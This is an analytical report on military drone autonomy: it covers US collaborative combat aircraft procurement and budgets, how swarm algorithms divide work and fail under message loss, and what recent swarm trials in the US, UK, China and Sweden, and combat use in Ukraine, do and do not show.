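The Air Force can reasonably choose the jets before the software because it buys mission autonomy separately and can replace disappointing software without replacing the jets. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI each received a six-month contract to bring their software as close as possible to the standard for first operational use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reported that the Air Force will then keep one or two of the companies for another six months before making its final choice. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its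 users a combat capability that meets their needs.

The argument is weaker for faults in the aircraft itself. New software can't add fuel capacity, and it may not make up for a poor sensor or an easily jammed radio link. Tests against jamming and a capable opponent could reveal such problems after the first jets have left the factory.

The Air Force has announced a target of over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. Stassis added an intermediate goal of 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. To meet it, the Air Force would have to add up to 350 aircraft in about two years, more than twice as many as it plans to buy in the rest of this decade. Later and possibly cheaper CCA designs may supply some of them.

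The Air Force had 1,098 crewed fighters in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). The full CCA fleet would be nearly as large. The Air Force says the CCAs will add to its crewed fighters, not replace them. The defence bills in both houses of Congress would bar the Air Force from counting CCAs toward the minimum number of fighters the law requires, so it could not use them to make up its present shortfall.

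Published figures for the budget differ. Military Times (2026) reported a total request of $2.37 billion for fiscal year 2027. It listed $996.5 million to buy aircraft, $150 million in advance for the following year's purchases and about $1.37 billion for research. These add up to about $2.52 billion, so the total seems to leave out the $150 million. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) put the request at $2.58 billion. Its figures include spare parts, which probably explain the remaining difference.

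| Fiscal year 2027 | Amount for CCA |
|---|---|
| Air Force request | $2.58 billion |
| Defence policy bill passed by the House | $2.44 billion |
| Defence policy bill from the Senate committee | $2.58 billion |
| Spending bill from the House committee | $2.54 billion |

The policy bills authorise programmes, and the spending bill provides the money. None had become law by 3 September 2026. The House's lower figure matches a cut of nearly $137 million to CCA research that MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reported. If the cut becomes law, it would reduce development spending but not the money for buying aircraft, which would widen the gap between the two.

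DefenseScoop (2026) noted in April that the available budget papers left out the number of aircraft the money would buy, and the Congressional Research Service's table doesn't include it either. The price is classified, but Helfrich said the Air Force was meeting or beating its goal of a third of the cost of an F-35, or less than roughly $30 million each. At $30 million each, the $996.5 million would buy about 33 jets if all of it were spent on aircraft. General Atomics said on 30 November that it was building jets with its own funds while the government's funding plans "mature".

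The Air Force is also trying to speed up testing. During the July exercise in Nevada, crews practised refuelling, rearming and relaunching YFQ-44As. Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, who commands the service's independent testers, told MeriTalk that they can use such exercises to gather data for decisions "well ahead of the normal process". Early data is valuable because engineers can still change the design. But results from a training exercise are harder to interpret than those from a planned trial, because nobody holds the conditions constant or repeats a run to check whether the result was luck.

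In early December, two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for CCAs. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, reported that the distance was about 1,785 miles and that neither model can refuel in the air. The trip therefore gives a rough minimum for their range, though a jet that has to fight and return would reach less than half as far.

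Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the unit preparing to use CCAs, said in September that the exercise would be the first live demonstration of a CCA mission from start to finish. The jets will join older and newer crewed fighters in a practice attack on an enemy's air power. Bartlett expected the CCAs to play a small part, and said that learning whether pilots trust them would be as valuable as finding out whether the radio and the target button work. The Air Force still has to check the radio and the button almost six months after ordering the aircraft, which suggests that testing is at an early stage.

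## How drones in a swarm divide work and what simulation misses

Drones in a swarm have to stay together without colliding, agree on what they have found and divide the work. They do this by exchanging messages, which can arrive late or not at all. Armed forces publish little about how their swarms coordinate, but civilian researchers describe similar methods in enough detail to show where the methods fail.

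### Flying as a group

In 1986 the programmer Craig Reynolds simulated a flock of birds using three rules. Each bird keeps a little distance from its neighbours, matches their heading and moves towards the middle of the group, without any plan for the flock as a whole.

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten small quadcopters outdoors near Bordeaux, each steering by only two of its neighbours. One setting controlled alignment, or how strongly a drone turned to match its neighbours' headings, and another controlled how strongly it turned towards them. The drones milled about in a loose cloud when alignment was weak and flew in the same direction, like a school of fish, when it was strong. The change from cloud to school took about 5 seconds and the change back about 15.

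In a narrow range of settings between these two states, small disturbances have large effects. When the team flew an intruder drone at the swarm in this range, the whole group turned sharply, then lined up again within 5 or 6 seconds. This sensitivity could help a swarm avoid a threat, but Verdoucq and colleagues warned that it also makes the group more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in its surroundings.

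### Agreeing on what they have found

Suppose three search drones have each estimated how far east of their base a missing hiker's phone is. They can combine their estimates with a *consensus algorithm*, in which each drone repeatedly moves its estimate part of the way towards its neighbours'. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote the update as

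xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k)]

Here xᵢ(k) is drone i's estimate after k rounds of messages, and the sum runs over its neighbours j. The weight aᵢⱼ sets how much neighbour j's estimate counts, and is 1 for every link in this example. The step size ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any drone has, or the estimates may never settle.

Let drone B exchange messages with A and C, which are too far apart to hear each other. B has two neighbours, so ε must be below ½. With ε = ¼, the estimates change as follows:

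| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | 130 m | 220 m |
| 1 | 107.5 m | 145 m | 197.5 m |
| 2 | 116.9 m | 148.8 m | 184.4 m |
| After many rounds | 150 m | 150 m | 150 m |

A and C end up with the average of all three estimates without messaging each other directly. This works as long as two-way links connect the whole group, directly or through other drones. If B fails early, A and C are left with different answers.

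Drones can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a fault stops C from updating its estimate, so it keeps broadcasting 220 m. A and B will then drift to 220 m, because in Olfati-Saber and colleagues' model, if one member's value never changes, all the others converge on it. If two members are stuck on different values, the group never agrees.

### Dividing search areas by auction

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a widely used method for dividing tasks among vehicles without an auctioneer. Each drone calculates its own bids and keeps a table of the best bid it has received for each task. It compares tables with its neighbours and gives up a task if another drone has made a better bid.

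In the simplest version, each drone takes one task at a time. Suppose three drones have three areas to search. Each drone's bid for an area is the number of minutes it needs to get there, and the lowest bid wins.

| Drone | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2** | 4 | 9 |
| B | 3 | **7** | 8 |
| C | 9 | 6 | **4** |

A and B first bid for North, and C bids for South. After they exchange tables, B gives up North because A's bid is lower. C's bid for South is also lower than B's, so B takes Centre. The bold figures mark the final assignment, which takes 13 minutes of flying in total.

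A planner with the whole table could do better by sending A to Centre and B to North. That would take 11 minutes of flying in total, and every drone would be in place after 4 minutes instead of 7. The auction misses this because A takes the area nearest to it, without allowing for the longer trip this leaves B. Some systems add a swapping step. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) describes a controller, tested in simulation, in which two neighbours trade places when this shortens their combined journey enough. Trading places would cut A and B's combined journey from 9 minutes to 7.

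### When a drone disappears

Now suppose B crashes three minutes into the search. It can't report the crash, so the tables on A and C still list Centre as B's. Without a further rule, no drone would ever search Centre.

One solution is to make claims expire, which lets the group replace B without help from a person or a ground station. While B is flying, it renews its claim every few seconds. After 30 seconds without a renewal, A and C treat Centre as free and bid to search it after their own areas. If each area takes ten minutes to search, A will finish North at minute 12 and reach Centre three minutes later, so it bids 15. C will finish South at minute 14 and needs five minutes to get there, so it bids 19. A wins and finishes Centre at minute 25, eight minutes later than B would have.

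Horaira's simulations suggest how much it matters to let claims expire. In most of them, 34 drones had to divide up the positions in a picture, such as a star or a heart. In the hardest setting, the drones had very short radio range, lost half of all messages and saw only part of the picture. An auction whose claims never expired succeeded in 5% of those runs, because one mistaken claim could block a position permanently. When claims expired and drones could bid again, the success rate was 89%, or 99% after tuning.

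Expiry can also cause failures. When Horaira shortened the radio range further and dropped 80% of messages, the auction without expiry succeeded in 97% of runs, while one tuned version with expiry succeeded in only 7%. At that level of loss, a working drone can go unheard for so long that the others treat it as dead and take its place. The best expiry time depends on how bad the links are, which can change during a flight.

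### Who makes the plan

Under central control, one computer collects every drone's position and sends out the assignments. It can find the best overall plan, as in the 11-minute example. In the hardest setting, Horaira's central planner needed a median of 100 time steps to form the picture, compared with 190 for his distributed controller. However, he gave the central planner perfect knowledge of every drone without needing any messages, an advantage no real ground station has. Central control also creates a single point of failure, because the whole group loses its planner if the computer or its radio fails.

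A group can instead follow a leader that flies with it, but the others need a way to replace the leader if it is lost. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), another robot automatically takes over from a failed "brain" robot, and the group reorganises around the replacement. The experiments included the loss of up to two-thirds of the robots and, in simulation, 30-second failures of all communication. A leader that still works but has lost contact with half of its group is a harder case, because that half may choose a new leader, leaving two leaders with different plans.

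Under fully distributed control, each drone decides for itself, using what it has sensed and what other drones have told it. Losing any one drone doesn't stop the group, but drones may act on different information. If messages between A and C fail after B's crash, both may search Centre, or each may leave it to the other. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in fault detection: central monitoring is highly effective but inflexible and has a single point of failure, while self-organised monitoring is flexible but less accurate and may react slowly.

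A "decentralised" flight test may still depend on one computer. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) describes a method designed for decentralised communication, but in a test with five drones over a football field in Toulouse, a single ground station did the calculations for all five. Verdoucq and colleagues' drones also received their commands through a ground control centre. These flights are good evidence of how the rules make a group move, but they don't show whether it could carry on without the ground station. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014), however, reported flights by ten drones with no central computer.

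### Why larger groups are harder

A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, which is 28 for eight drones and 4,560 for 96. The larger swarm has 12 times as many drones but 163 times as many links, so direct contact between all the drones soon fills the available radio capacity as a swarm grows.

In most designs, drones exchange messages only with those nearby. This suits task sharing because vehicles close to each other are the most likely to choose the same task, as Whitten, Johnson and colleagues noted. But traffic still grows with the size of the group. In Horaira's simulations, a drone received messages from about 10 neighbours in a group of 20 and 37 in a group of 300. Each message also contained a table with one entry per position, so messages were longer in the larger group. Each drone received roughly 200 entries per time step in the small group and 11,100 in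 the large one, about 55 times as many. Horaira did not model bandwidth limits, so these simulations can't show whether a real radio network could carry that much traffic.

Talking only to neighbours also adds delay, because information has to pass from drone to drone. If each step takes a tenth of a second and a message needs ten steps, it arrives a second late. A few long-distance links can help a great deal. Olfati-Saber and colleagues cited work on networks of 1,000 members with ten links each, where randomly rewiring the links raised a measure of how fast the group agrees more than 1,500-fold. Drones have less freedom to rewire their links, because radio range limits which ones they can form.

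Conflicting plans also become more likely as a swarm grows. If each drone independently has a 1% chance of missing an important update, the chance that at least one misses it is about 8% for eight drones and 62% for 96. In practice, drones often miss updates together, because one hill or one jammer can cut off many of them at once.

Settings that work for a small swarm may also fail in a larger one. When Verdoucq and colleagues doubled their simulated swarm from 10 drones to 20, the alignment rule had to be about twice as strong for the drones to fly in the same direction.

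### What lost messages do to a plan

In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) compared ways of dividing ten targets among four simulated robots. In one part of the study, the robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving. Lott and Honary called a plan stable if it gave every target to exactly one robot and then did not change for more than ten rounds of messages.

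| How the robots divide targets | Stable plans with perfect links | Stable plans with half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Auction in which robots bid for lists of tasks | 98 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Comparing how much each target adds to a route | 70 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Evolving and exchanging plans for the whole team | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Predicting the other robots' plans, then checking | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
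| Each robot solving the whole assignment itself | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The auction, a later version of Choi and colleagues' method, did badly even with four robots. With half the messages lost, it reached a complete, conflict-free plan in 35 trials but kept it stable in only 9.

The last method's perfect score is less impressive because every robot started with the same correct list of targets and positions. Each could calculate the same plan without sending any planning messages, so message loss could not disrupt the planning. Drones on a real search would often know different things. When the robots moved and had to update each other over poor links, those using this method made an average of 1.7 repeat visits per mission to targets that a teammate had already reached.

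These failures mostly waste time. The robots could correct their plans as they moved. With 40% of messages lost, the longest route under the plan-evolving method grew by only 11%, which may be acceptable for a search team.

Message loss can also change which settings work best. A related study, *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), varied how many future tasks each of four simulated robots could reserve. With perfect links, the auction needed the least total travel when each robot could reserve up to 12 tasks. With a quarter of messages lost, the best limit was two. Keeping the limit at 12 increased total travel by 14% and the longest route by 30%, probably because robots held on to more outdated claims. The method based on predicting teammates' plans needed no such change.

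The benchmark is much weaker evidence about collisions. Its simulator could drop messages about tasks but always delivered those that kept robots from moving into the same space, so it couldn't show whether losing those messages would make robots collide. In Horaira's simulation, each drone instead sensed its neighbours directly and kept out of their space. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, but the simulation assumed they sensed each other's positions exactly.

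### From simulation to open air

Verdoucq and colleagues ran the same control software in simulation and outdoors, so their study tests the sim-to-real gap for swarms. In simulation, the sensitive range between cloud and school was at alignment settings of 0.05 to 0.075, and the drones were fully lined up by 0.1. Outdoors, the sensitive range was 0.1 to 0.2. An engineer who chose 0.1 because it gave steady flight in simulation would have put the real swarm at the edge of its least predictable range.

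The researchers thought the shift most likely came from their simplified model of how a drone moves. They attributed the noisier results outdoors to message delays, transmission errors and wind, none of which they had simulated. The wind was 18 to 22 km/h, with stronger gusts. They ran 100 simulations for each setting but made far fewer flights, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain.

Other teams have reported a closer match between simulation and real flights. In *An Efficient Real-Time Planning Method for Swarm Robotics* (2025), a swarm flew outdoors at up to 2 metres per second and kept at least 0.8 metres between drones, much as it had in simulation. The obstacles were sparse and the speed was low, which left more time to correct errors. The Toulouse team also limited its drones to 2.5 metres per second. Its commands passed through several devices before reaching each drone, and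 the team did not study how the resulting delay affected the flights. A faster drone travels further during the same delay, so results from slow flights may not carry over to fast ones.

### Failures of the whole group

Some failures appear only when drones interact, so a test of one drone would not reveal them. Engineers call these failures *emergent*, meaning that they come from the way the group's rules combine.

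*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes a study in which the roboticists Winfield and Nembrini examined how a swarm of wheeled robots coped with faults while moving as a group. A robot that failed completely caused less trouble than one whose only fault was that its wheels would not turn. The other robots still treated the stuck robot as a member of the group and stayed with it, so the whole swarm stopped moving. Testing that robot alone would have revealed the broken wheels, but not their effect on the rest of the swarm.

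The same kind of fault could affect the search auction. If B's motors weaken but its radio still works, it will keep renewing its claim on Centre while barely moving, so the claim won't expire. Horaira's controller guards against this by making a drone give up its position if it makes no progress for a set time. But the drone has to detect its own lack of progress, and a faulty position sensor could prevent that.

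Partial faults are common because parts wear out gradually. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that motor and sensor failures could greatly reduce how well groups of robots foraged, depending on the robots' behaviour, surroundings and group size. It proposed sending worn robots back for maintenance before they fail, which departs from the usual view that a swarm can keep working despite losing some of its members. Switching off a few drones during a trial tests only the easier kind of fault. A harder trial would include a drone that flies at half speed, or reports the wrong position, while its radio works normally.

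## Swarm trials and combat use

Armed forces seldom mention faulty drones when they announce a swarm trial. Few announcements include all the more basic facts an outsider needs to judge the trial: how many drones flew together, who chose the targets, whether anyone jammed the radio links or satellite navigation, whether the weapons were live, and who published the result.

### A live strike on inflatable tanks

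In January 2026, a single operator at Camp Blanding in Florida sent explosive-carrying drones at a column of inflatable tanks. One of the four small drones led the other three to their targets, which exploded at almost the same time, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). Officials called it the first armed swarm strike on American soil. The drones were first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot normally steers one at a time through an onboard camera.

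DefenseScoop dated the strike to 8 January, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* dated it to 13 January. The later date is probably that of Auterion's announcement, which Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) carried with the date 13 January.

Auterion, which supplied the software, said the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes. When DefenseScoop asked a defence official about AI, the official did not say whether the drones had used any. A drone can fly to a chosen point and avoid other drones without machine learning, so the strike may have involved much less AI than the word "swarm" suggests.

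The strike's main achievement was that one person did the work of three. The simultaneous hits were less significant, because three pilots could also have timed them by counting down over the radio. Auterion's chief executive concluded that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete", but three hits on a range are weak evidence for that.

The choice of target also limits what the strike can show. At Camp Blanding, the operator assigned an inflatable tank as the target. Armies use these as decoys, hoping the enemy will waste weapons on them. In a war, the same hit would have been a mistake that only the operator could have prevented. Neither account mentions jamming or whether another drone could have taken over if the leader had crashed.

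Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx, has controlled larger groups. It ran 20 drones during a US Army exercise in Hawaii. In Munich in December 2025, it ran ten drones from three manufacturers, eight of them short-range attack drones and two fixed-wing scouts. Mixing manufacturers makes coordination harder because the aircraft differ in speed, endurance and how they respond to commands. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that these earlier events used "live payloads", but a payload can be a camera as well as a warhead. The drones in Hawaii cannot have carried out an explosive strike if the one at Camp Blanding was the first on American soil.

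### Swarm Forge

The Camp Blanding strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project that pairs military units with companies to test swarms and field them quickly. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*, the Pentagon wrote in the project's call for proposals that the United States "currently lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use large, coordinated groups of cheap robots.

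The call set a higher standard than the January strike had met. Companies had to fly at least four drones at once. Officials also wanted to see software and drones from several suppliers working together, control without a single point of failure, and drones that could navigate and communicate despite jamming. The swarm was supposed to carry out whole missions, such as finding, tracking and striking a target.

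The list also included recognition software that operators can adjust during a mission, including the confidence level required to label something a target. Suppose ten tanks and fifty tractors are spread over an area. A strict setting might label six tanks and one tractor as targets, while a looser one might label nine tanks and eight tractors. An operator could reasonably prefer either, depending on whether the swarm is scouting or attacking. But a trial score applies only to the setting the team used, and the system may perform quite differently if an operator loosens that setting in combat.

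Officials asked for "minimal operator intervention" under "meaningful human command". A person could satisfy both by setting a clear task and leaving the details to the software, but it is hard to decide which choices count as details. Assigning a search area to a particular drone probably counts as one, but deciding that a vehicle is hostile does not.

The Pentagon scheduled the resulting event, Crucible 2, for 22–26 June 2026 at Camp Blanding. It chose 25 companies from 133 submissions (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). Some of the companies were there only to observe, so 25 is not the number of swarms that flew.

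The Pentagon originally planned to use the Florida event to narrow the field, but by June it intended to give all the selected companies contracts to continue the work. A Swarm Forge contract is therefore evidence that a company made a promising proposal, but not that it performed well at the event.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published scores. Lockheed Martin (2026), one of the 25 companies, said its software had demonstrated offensive and defensive capabilities there, but gave no number of drones, targets or attempts. Even a short table of results would have helped readers compare the swarms, because the companies were on the same range in the same week. Such comparisons are very hard when each manufacturer picks its own task and weather.

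### Giving orders in plain language

Swarm Forge tests groups of drones. The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which the Pentagon opened on 13 January 2026, is for software that links a commander to a mixed fleet. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to describe "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus.

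A commander might tell a swarm, "Watch the bridge until dark, but stay clear of the village." The software has to turn this into positions for each drone, a finishing time and a boundary around the village. If it sets the boundary at 200 metres when the commander meant two kilometres, every drone will use the wrong boundary. A group of human pilots would be less likely to all make the same mistake, since one of them might ask how far away to stay. Donovan said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. In this example, the software could show the boundary on a map for the commander to check before any drone moves.

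The competition runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails a round is out. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* described five phases over six months, from writing software to real-world testing, with later phases to include finding targets and ultimately engaging them. Several defence officials said that generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, should only translate commands and should not control how the drones behave. (OpenAI, which is taking part through a partner, limits its own contribution to functions such as voice control.)

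Elimination rounds quickly discard weak software, but surviving them is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If 32 companies entered and each had an even chance of passing each of five rounds, on average one would pass all five by luck. Repeated runs of the same task would separate luck from skill.

*Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (Newsroom America, 2026) relayed a Pentagon statement of 19 November 2026 that the programme had "advanced". The statement described what evaluators looked for, including software that works with many kinds of vehicle and lets an operator task and understand them. It named no winner and gave no fleet size, and the challenge was still under way. The six-month competition opened in January and was due to finish in the summer, so either the schedule has slipped or the Pentagon has extended it.

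Max Strasiser, the official quoted in the statement, is also helping to set up the military command that would use such software. He said the Orchestrator cuts operator workload, but the statement included no measurements to support this.

### Who pays for the swarms

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which Donovan led when the challenge opened, is the Pentagon body meant to unify American work on drones and other uncrewed systems. It has absorbed the Replicator programme. Its director, Major General Marks, told senators in March that the group puts operators and engineers side by side and stress-tests the technology "to define its operational limits" (Marks, 2026, *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). The statement did not include those limits, which would be among the most useful facts the group could release.

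Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reported that the Pentagon had asked for nearly $54 billion for the DAWG in fiscal year 2027, up from $225.9 million. Part of this more than 200-fold increase reflects a change in bookkeeping. An official explained that the request combines all of the department's uncrewed efforts for the first time.

Most of the money would also go to things other than coordination. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gave this breakdown:

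| Purpose | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defences against uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Collaborative autonomy, the category closest to swarming, makes up about 8% of the total. That share would still be about 20 times the group's entire current budget.

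The Pentagon wants one person to control many drones because of how many it plans to buy. The US Army expects a $1 billion programme to pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, trained pilots may soon be scarcer than drones, and an army that still needs one pilot per drone could leave many of its drones unused.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to put the scattered programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to reach its first level of readiness, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. That leaves about ten months to learn what its swarms can reliably do. The new command also needs approval from Congress.

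### Drones that block other drones

In September 2026 Lockheed Martin described a defensive swarm called CARI, which it had demonstrated at a US Army technology event. A radar detects an approaching group of drones. Software then triggers a truck-mounted launcher to release the defenders, calculates where to block the attackers and assigns each defender a position. The defenders fly there without colliding and form what the company calls a three-dimensional wall, which changes shape as the attackers turn, split up or speed up.

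A wall of drones 100 metres wide and 50 metres high, with one drone every ten metres, would need 66 drones, and a small attack drone could still fly between them. The wall therefore works only if its drones can move to hit attackers that come through. In CARI, they start to do this when an operator switches them to a mode in which each can lock onto an attacker.

Automating the launch of defensive drones makes sense because there is little time to respond. If the radar first detects attackers two kilometres away, and they fly at 40 metres per second, they will arrive in 50 seconds. If the defenders need 25 seconds to get into position, a person who takes ten seconds to approve the launch uses much of the remaining time. A mistaken launch is also less dangerous than a mistaken strike, since defenders that only form a barrier can return or land, although drones that go on to ram something could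 hit a friendly aircraft.

The company reported that drones locked onto their targets, "establishing the ability for active intercepts". This wording suggests that they did not hit any, and the company gave no intercept count. It also reported that the wall stayed effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. That would be good evidence if the wall had eight drones but weak evidence if it had 40, and the company did not say how many flew or whether the team had cut the connections on purpose.

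US Africa Command has tested a similar idea, a "curtain" of defensive drones. Its five-day test compared an attack by a single drone with a coordinated attack by several, a good design because it can reveal whether the defence gets worse as the attackers coordinate. DVIDS's *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* reports that the system tracked the threats, directed the defenders towards them almost in real time and responded faster than in an earlier test. But DroneXL (2026) pointed out that the command released no confirmed number of intercepts, and argued that tracking a swarm is easier than knocking drones down reliably for less than the attacker spent on them.

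These are among the few swarm trials with a moving opponent. Unlike inflatable tanks, opposing drones can split into two groups, which forces the software to divide its work again within seconds. The opponents still belonged to the test team, and neither announcement described them jamming the defenders.

### British and allied trials

British trials have been smaller and slower, and in some ways more realistic. Dstl tested two systems, one from Saab-owned BlueBear and one from a group of companies led by Applied Intuition. The resulting test bed has eight drones, and soldiers have used it for eight weeks of experiments. It is mainly meant to support troops with tasks such as reconnaissance.

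Eight weeks of use by soldiers can reveal problems that a one-day demonstration can miss, such as flat batteries, confusing displays or a radio that fails in wet weather. The British Army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027 before it decides what to buy. Dstl judged the experiments successful but did not publish how often the drones found what they were looking for or how often a soldier had to intervene.

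Soldiers from Britain, Australia and the United States tested drone swarms on Salisbury Plain in 2026 under AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership. Operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics*. Using software that an Australian soldier called "pretty simple AI", the drones flew to an area, divided it among themselves, scanned it and sent back images.

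The conditions were difficult for the sensors. The drones searched in almost continuous rain through woodland, where branches hide vehicles and break up their outlines. During the trial, the teams improved the recognition software by having it identify objects and then confirming whether it was right. An army at war would want to do the same, but this makes the results of the last missions easier to misread. Software that has improved on one wood and one set of vehicles may do worse in a different country against different vehicles.

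According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the biggest achievement was a system for sharing information between the three countries' swarms. Each country's drones send information to a national server, which forwards it to the other two countries' servers. Because the three countries took turns flying, the trial tested whether armies can exchange what their drones find, but not whether British and American drones can divide up a task between them in the air. The trial also relied on the servers and the links to them, which an enemy would try to disrupt.

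The British Army cited jamming in Ukraine as one reason it wants AI-guided swarms, since drones that can work by themselves depend less on a link to a pilot. Neither account of the Salisbury Plain trial mentions jamming. The countries had to agree on rules for what a swarm may do, which the army compared to giving orders to a soldier. Such rules matter even for reconnaissance drones, because their reports can lead another unit to open fire.

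Next year's trial will add computer-generated drones to the real ones to reach the size of swarm that an army might use in combat. This is a sensible way to test whether the command software and its operators can cope with a larger group. It tests flying less well, because a virtual drone cannot crash into a real one. Virtual drones also won't add to radio traffic unless the engineers send their messages over the real network.

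### China's larger numbers

The largest announced numbers come from China. On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV covered a test by the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology and reported that a single soldier could control more than 200 drones. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), drawing on the South China Morning Post, said these were fixed-wing drones launched simultaneously from several vehicles.

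The footage showed researchers at a screen with the live status of multiple drones. CCTV's narration provided the other details, including the claim that each drone could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. A status screen is poor evidence of how many drones are in the air because it can display simulated aircraft as easily as real ones, and CCTV said the swarm had trained with both.

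"Control" can also mean very different things. A soldier can control 200 drones by pressing a button that launches them on routes planned the day before. Giving the whole group a new task after half of it is lost would be much harder. CCTV's claim that the drones divide tasks among themselves suggests the harder kind of control, but a viewer cannot tell from the footage which kind took place.

A researcher at the university said their team had tested an anti-jamming algorithm under electromagnetic interference, and that drones using it could still plan their own routes and search an area together. Few Western announcements claim as much. But the report did not give the number of drones in that test or specify whether the interference blocked satellite navigation, the link to the operator or the links between drones. These problems need different remedies. A drone without satellite navigation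 can compare the ground below with a stored map, while one that has lost contact with its neighbours has to estimate what they are doing.

Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) read the test as part of a broader effort that emphasises rapid mass launches, control by one soldier and automatic division of tasks. They found it more noteworthy that the Chinese military has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. Earlier in January, state television had also shown a naval unit practising against several waves of attack drones. Regular training is probably better evidence than a 200-drone launch that units are learning to use drones and to defend against them.

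CETC, a large Chinese electronics group, has claimed that one person can control a swarm of 96 drones with its Atlas system, which state television showed in March 2026. According to Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, CETC's engineers said the drones can still complete the mission together "even with zero signal".

"Zero signal" could mean that the drones lose contact with their operator but can still communicate with each other, or that they cannot exchange messages at all. In either case, nobody can call them back. Swarm software could plausibly handle the first case. The claim is harder to accept in full for the second. Drones that start with the same list of targets can divide the work without communicating, as in Lott and Honary's simulations, but they would not detect that one of them had crashed.

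Hosford thought that similar claims from Chinese civilian companies lend CETC's some credibility. They do suggest that the necessary parts are widely available in China, but many of those companies are looking for customers too, and several untested claims are only slightly stronger evidence than one. The Chinese numbers are still worth taking seriously, because China has the factories and engineers to fly very large groups. How well such a group would work under enemy fire and jamming is still unknown.

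### A drone that picked its own target

In most of the trials for which the human role was published, a person chose the target or had to confirm it. However, Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September 2026 that a drone in a Swedish test had selected a target and bombed it successfully, relying on a map that a person had drawn.

When a person draws a map of where a drone may strike, they make their decision earlier. They must judge whether it is acceptable to hit anything in the area that the software might mistake for a target, rather than whether a particular vehicle is hostile. That depends heavily on the size and contents of the area. If the software wrongly classifies one civilian vehicle in 50 as a target, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% in an area with five civilian vehicles and 33% in an area with 20.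 Vehicles also move, so an area that was empty when the person drew the map may not be empty when the drone arrives.

The Swedish strike showed that a single drone can now choose a target and attack it in one automatic sequence on a range, but one success cannot establish how often its software chooses correctly. If each drone in a swarm had this ability, a mistake in the shared map or recognition software would affect all of them.

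### What has reached the battlefield

Israel reportedly used the first known true drone swarm in combat, against Hamas in Gaza in 2021, according to DefenseScoop. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units were using software from a company called Swarmer. An officer told the newspaper that his unit had used it more than 100 times. A typical mission used three drones, one to scout and two to drop bombs, and the largest used eight. People chose the target and decided whether to attack, and the drones coordinated with one another to set when each would strike.

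More than 100 missions by one unit are much better evidence of usefulness than a single demonstration, because soldiers at war are unlikely to keep using a tool that does not help, and Russian forces jam drones heavily. But the officer did not give a success rate, so it is unclear how the software compares with three pilots doing the same job. The drones also had little autonomy. They coordinated which of two bombers went first, but they did not choose what to bomb.

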